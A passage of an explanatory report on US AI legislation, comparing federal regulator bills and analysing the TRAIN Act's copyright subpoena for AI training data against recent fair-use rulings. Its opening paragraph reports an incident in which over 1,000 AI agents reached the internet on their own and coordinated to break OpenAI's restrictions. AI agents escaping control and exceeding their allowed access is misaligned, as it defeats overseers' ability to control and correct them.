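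The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release. Sanders's office justified the bill partly by citing an incident at OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Neither S. 1671 nor the later Bennet–Welch proposal would clearly cover such internal systems.

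Also in September 2026, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a narrower bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on the talks. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and by mid-September they had not published the bill's text.

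| Plan | Whom it would regulate | When it would act | What it could forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (2023) | Digital platforms, with extra rules for the most important | Mostly once a service is public | Conduct that breaks the act or the Commission's rules |
| Bennet–Welch proposal (2026) | Developers of frontier models | Before release | Release without the necessary safeguards |
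| Graham–Warren bill (2023) | Digital platforms, above all the dominant ones | While a platform operates | Operating a dominant platform without a license |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Developers of advanced AI | From development onward | Superintelligence, and other advanced development until rules exist |
| Senate draft (2026) | Developers of the most capable models | Before release | Release of a model that the government judges unsafe |

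The plans also differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under S. 1671 and the Senate draft, companies could carry on, so a slow or understaffed regulator would benefit them. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, development would stay paused until the agency was ready, and a president could prolong the pause by not setting up the agency. The sponsors think the danger justifies this. People who share Altman's worry about China would consider the pause the plan's worst feature, even though the bill would require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

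Welch's proposal with Bennet, which came almost three weeks after the Sanders–Casar announcement, shows his own position most clearly. It calls for judging frontier models one at a time, without a general pause. Like the Senate draft, it would let the government stop a release, but the draft's treatment of state laws conflicts with what Welch supported in January.

### State laws and a national regulator

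In January 2026, Welch backed Ed Markey's States' Right to Regulate AI Act, a bill against Trump's executive order on state AI laws. The sponsors also filed it as an amendment to a spending package. In a statement from his office, Welch said that the order was "tying states' hands" at a time when the country should be working to make AI safer, and he asked Congress to reverse it "so we can get to work on commonsense policies at the federal level".

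These two positions are compatible. Congress can create a federal regulator without preempting (overriding) state law, and S. 1671 would preempt very little of it. The executive order was meant to remove state rules before any national ones had replaced them. Welch's belief that Congress is too slow is a reason to let states act in the meantime. *Slaughter* is another, because state attorneys general could still enforce state laws if a president dismissed the commissioners or told them to do nothing.

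Companies that operate nationally would bear the cost, because they would have to follow both the Commission's rules and those of every state with its own AI law. Large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than start-ups can, so Altman's second danger applies here too. A compromise might override state laws on the safety of frontier models but let states regulate matters such as hiring or children's use of chatbots. Supporters of Markey's bill may be open to such a compromise. Klobuchar was a cosponsor, and eight months later she was negotiating a draft that would override state laws in return for federal duties.

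### A select committee instead

Democrats won majorities in both chambers, starting in January 2027, in the November 2026 midterm elections, and their senators began to debate how to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). One idea was a select committee, which the Senate sets up for a particular subject. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan one by 10 September, before the election. The Office of Senator Gallego listed its tasks, including hearings on national security and studies of AI's effects on workers, children and elections. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported a similar call from Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on 29 September.

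John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised AI in the contest for majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. In a letter to both on 19 November, he wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked for a "day-one plan" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of AI models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested that Congress consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. He argued that a select committee could "help the Senate keep pace with this rapidly evolving technology".

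A Senate select committee is a different remedy for Welch's complaint about Congress. It could give senators more knowledge and a staff that follows the subject full time. It could not write binding rules for companies or stop the release of a model, and any bill that came out of its work would still have to pass both chambers. But the Senate can create one by its own resolution, without the House or the president's signature, and *Slaughter* does not apply to a committee of Congress, so it is a much easier step than a commission while Trump is in office.

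Van Hollen replied on 23 November with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, alongside oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also promised to move bills that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. For the longer term, he wanted a regulatory framework "capable of keeping pace with tomorrow's advances", which could include an agency like Welch's but does not commit him to one.

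Schumer had already tried to educate the Senate about AI through his forums in 2023. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls his decision to do much of this work in private a "consequential mistake." Hickok and Rotenberg write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and had objected to the private meetings in a letter to Schumer in June 2023. They now want whoever leads the new majority to hold the Senate's discussions of AI in public.

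## Welch's bills on AI training data

Welch's main copyright bill, the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, would rely on the existing federal courts rather than a new agency. Musicians, writers and other creators currently have no reliable way to find out whether an AI company trained a model on their work. According to *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025*, from Welch's office, very few companies share how they trained their models, and the law does not require them to tell creators.

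To win an infringement case, a copyright owner must prove that the defendant actually copied the work, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). With AI training, the copying takes place on the company's own computers, and the finished model may never produce anything resembling the original. Courts can order a company to hand over its records, but usually only after someone has sued it. An owner may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the records that would show whether the work was copied.

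At a hearing in May 2026, Welch told Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, that artists without this information "basically lose any protection that copyright is intended to provide". She agreed that the problem needs attention, according to *Welch Highlights Bills to Support Farmers, Protect Creators in Hearing* (Senator Peter Welch's office, 2026). Welch overstated the problem somewhat, since the Congressional Research Service cites a survey that counted more than 150 lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies in the United States. But many creators cannot afford to sue just to find out whether they have a case.

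### How a subpoena would work

Welch introduced the first version, S. 5379, alone in November 2024, and it lapsed a few weeks later. He introduced the current version, S. 2455, on 24 July 2025 with Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrat Adam Schiff.

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) relies on subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. The "legal or beneficial owner" of a right under copyright could request one, as could anyone authorized to act for the owner. A songwriter who has transferred a copyright to a publisher in return for royalties is a typical beneficial owner.

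The owner would file a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court. The declaration must state a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used at least part of one of the owner's works to train a generative AI model. Because the test is subjective, a sincere belief is enough even if it is unreasonable. The owner must also swear to be seeking the records to find out whether the developer used the work, and promise to use them only to protect the owner's rights.

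If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must sign the subpoena, and no judge reviews the request first. The developer must then "expeditiously" provide either copies of the works it used or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" those works. The bill sets no deadline in days. Copyright owners can ask only about their own works, but a sincere belief that the developer used one of them is enough to ask about all of them.

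The owner may not share the records "without proper authorization or consent". The bill does not specify who can give this authorization, so it is unclear whether an owner could attach the records to a lawsuit without first asking the developer or a judge.

The ordinary federal rules for document subpoenas would apply as far as practicable. They let a company ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that is too burdensome, and let a judge punish a company that ignores one. If a developer failed to comply, the TRAIN Act would also have the court presume that the developer copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

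Welch's first version, the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2024), had the same presumption but fewer protections for developers, with no confidentiality duty and no penalty for requests made in bad faith. It also applied to anyone who "develops or deploys" a generative model, which could have included a shop that put another company's chatbot on its website. The 2025 version excludes noncommercial end users and applies only to those who design, produce, own or substantially modify a model and who also help to select its training data or use that data to train it.

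### A songwriter and a music model

Suppose a songwriter in Burlington hears a track from Suno, a service that generates songs from written prompts, and thinks the chorus sounds much like one of hers. Under the TRAIN Act, she could swear to her suspicion before the federal court in Vermont and send Suno the subpoena. Suno would then have to search its training records for her song, which might be difficult. The copyright in a song is separate from the copyright in any recording of it, so if she owns the song, Suno would have to look for every version it used, including covers by other musicians.

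If Suno found the song, she would have proof of copying. If Suno ignored the subpoena, the presumption would leave her in nearly the same position. She could then ask for a license fee or sue, although she would have to register her copyright before suing. Suno could still argue that its copying was fair use, which the law allows without the owner's permission.

Suno has already made this argument in a real case. Sony Music and Universal sued it over its newer models in September 2026, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). In its reply the following month, Suno admitted that it had built its models from millions of recordings and had taken training audio from YouTube, but it pleaded fair use, as PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reported. In the labels' first case, filed in June 2024, the two sides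 have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could settle whether the training was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The songwriter could therefore get her proof within weeks but wait years to learn whether it helps her.

She might also claim that the generated track itself copies her song. The training records would help her show that Suno had access to her song, but she would still have to convince a court that the two songs are substantially similar. A track that only imitates her style would probably not infringe her copyright.

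### What the courts have decided about training

American courts judge fair use case by case. They consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. By late 2026 no federal appeals court had applied this test to the training of a generative model.

In June 2025 two judges in the same California district court ruled for AI companies on training, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training the Claude model on books was fair use, partly because it served a very different purpose from the books. It also held that downloading pirated books to keep in a central library was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to copyright owners and their lawyers, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

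In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use but criticized the authors for presenting too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought large numbers of competing AI-generated books could count against a developer in a later case, even if none of them copied an author's words. The *Bartz* judge took a narrower view of market harm. This disagreement matters greatly to musicians because a service like Suno can produce songs far faster than they can.

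On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence in the first appeals decision on AI training. ROSS, a defunct start-up, had used 2,243 summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both products help people find relevant law (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). ROSS's tool returned passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, so the ruling does not settle whether training chatbots or music generators is fair use. Copyright lawyers still expect other parties to test its reasoning in those cases very soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

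In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defense in a copyright case. The Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some AI training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

The *Bartz* case also shows a gap in the TRAIN Act. Anthropic lost on how it had obtained and kept the books, and it had used only part of its pirated library for training. A TRAIN Act subpoena would cover only the works a developer trained on, and the developer could comply with a list that did not show where it got each copy. An author might learn that a company had used her book but not that the company had pirated it, though the piracy may be the more valuable fact.

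### The arguments for and against the bill

Welch thinks people should be able to find out whether their work was used to train a company's AI, and "should get compensated if it was". The bill would let them find out but would not provide for compensation. In Senator Peter Welch's office's *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), Hawley accused the companies of "stealing" from creators, and Schiff said the bill would affirm rights that creators have. Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose music industry gives her an obvious interest in the subject.

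The bill's supporters include the Authors Guild, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several songwriters' groups, and the music companies Universal and Warner. The large music companies can already afford to sue, so the subpoena would matter most to individuals and small publishers. It might also keep some disputes from reaching a judge. Tracey Armstrong, who runs the licensing body Copyright Clearance Center, said the bill would let copyright owners get information without filing infringement suits, according to Representative Madeleine Dean's office.

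In an article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Jiaxin Chen argued that proof of use would also help copyright owners and their collecting societies negotiate licenses. This is plausible while the law remains uncertain, because a developer may choose to pay rather than risk losing in court. If the courts decide that most training is fair use, such proof will help them much less in negotiations.

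Chen also set out the main costs for developers, who would need to spend staff time and money documenting their data from collection through to training. The bill's text contains no explicit duty to keep records, though some of its supporters have described it as setting record-keeping standards. Developers would still have a reason to keep them, because a developer that did not know what it had trained on might be unable to comply and so face the presumption. The bill is unclear on whether a company that honestly has no records has failed to comply. This could be a serious problem for developers that have deleted old datasets, because the bill would take effect immediately and has no exception for existing models.

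Searching the training data may be difficult even with good records. The data for a large model can include billions of web pages, and the same lyrics may appear on hundreds of them without the writer's name. A search for exact copies would miss altered versions, while a looser search would produce false matches, and the bill would require certainty. Still, searching for particular works is easier than finding and paying the owner of every work in a dataset, because the person making the request can identify the works and supply copies to search for.

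Developers also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. Records about a large publisher's whole catalog could reveal much more about how a developer built its dataset than records about one songwriter, which would reveal little. The confidentiality duty helps, but a publisher developing its own AI products would still know what the records showed.

The danger of abuse is harder to deal with. Welch modeled the process on the subpoenas that copyright owners use to identify people who post pirated material online. A clerk issues both kinds of subpoena, but the existing kind requires the owner to point to particular infringing material. Under the TRAIN Act, a sincere suspicion would be enough. A collecting society with a million members could send requests in bulk at little cost to its members, and responding to them could ruin a small developer.

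A developer could ask the court to punish a request made in bad faith, but Chen questioned whether this would prevent strategic misuse. It is hard to prove that someone did not believe what they swore. The bill also borrows its penalties from a federal rule that normally gives people 21 days to withdraw an improper filing before the other side can ask for sanctions. Congress could require a reasonable belief instead of a sincere one, but that would shut out some of the people the bill is meant to help, who have little evidence because the developer holds it.

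### Disclosure on request and disclosure to the public

The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template for these summaries, developers identify the main datasets and the internet domains from which they took the most material. The template does not require a list of individual works, partly to protect trade secrets.

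Schiff has also proposed a general duty to disclose with Utah Republican John Curtis. Their CLEAR Act would require developers to give notice of the copyrighted works they used at least 30 days before a model's commercial release, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026).

| Law or bill | Who gets the information | When | What they learn |
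|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | The copyright owner who asks | After training | Which of the owner's works the developer used |
| CLEAR Act | The US Copyright Office | Before commercial release | Which copyrighted works the developer used |
| EU AI Act | The public | When the model reaches the EU market | The main sources of the training data |

Perlmutter told Welch that much of the debate over general disclosure had been about how much detail to require. She called the TRAIN Act "a very creative idea" and an alternative, similar in some ways to one under discussion in France. General disclosure and the TRAIN Act would work well together. A European summary might tell the Burlington songwriter that a company had taken text from a lyrics website, but not whether it had used her song. That could give her good grounds to suspect it had, and she could then use a TRAIN Act subpoena to find out.

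### Consent and digital replicas

In the previous Congress, Welch introduced the AI CONSENT Act, which would have required online platforms to get people's express informed consent before using their personal data to train AI. The bill lapsed in January 2025. The TRAIN Act, by contrast, would let copyright owners find out what a developer has already done with their work but would give them no power to refuse.

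The two bills also protect different people. A photographer usually owns the copyright to a portrait they take, but the picture is also personal data about the person in it. The TRAIN Act would help the photographer, while the AI CONSENT Act could have helped the person in the picture if a platform wanted to train a model on it.

On 22 April 2026, Welch and Blackburn met more than 20 musicians at the Capitol to discuss the TRAIN Act and the NO FAKES Act. Welch said the TRAIN Act would "give power back to creators" (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The NO FAKES Act, which he cosponsors, concerns digital replicas. A June press release from his office wrongly said it would also protect copyrighted works from AI training.

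Copyright law does little about replicas. A new song that imitates a famous singer's voice may not infringe copyright, because it need not copy existing music or lyrics. When Welch spoke for the NO FAKES Act in committee that month, he described a fake video that showed Becca Balint, Vermont's representative in the House, taking positions she completely opposes. He was as concerned about voters being deceived as about performers' incomes, which fits the priority he gave to disinformation in 2023.

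### Where the TRAIN Act stands

Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the TRAIN Act in the House as H.R. 7209 on 22 January 2026. Its text is identical to the Senate bill's, according to GovInfo, the government's document service. Each bill went to its chamber's Judiciary Committee, and neither committee is known to have voted on its bill. In late November, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still listed both bills only as introduced.

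The NO FAKES Act has gone further than the TRAIN Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously and sent it to the full Senate, as Siler reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). The TRAIN Act has not progressed in that committee, even though all four of its Senate sponsors are members.

Like the platform bill, the TRAIN Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Chen thought President Trump might veto it because it would add to developers' costs. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how the courts decide whether training is fair use. The sponsors can reply that the Act leaves that question to the courts and would only give them better evidence.
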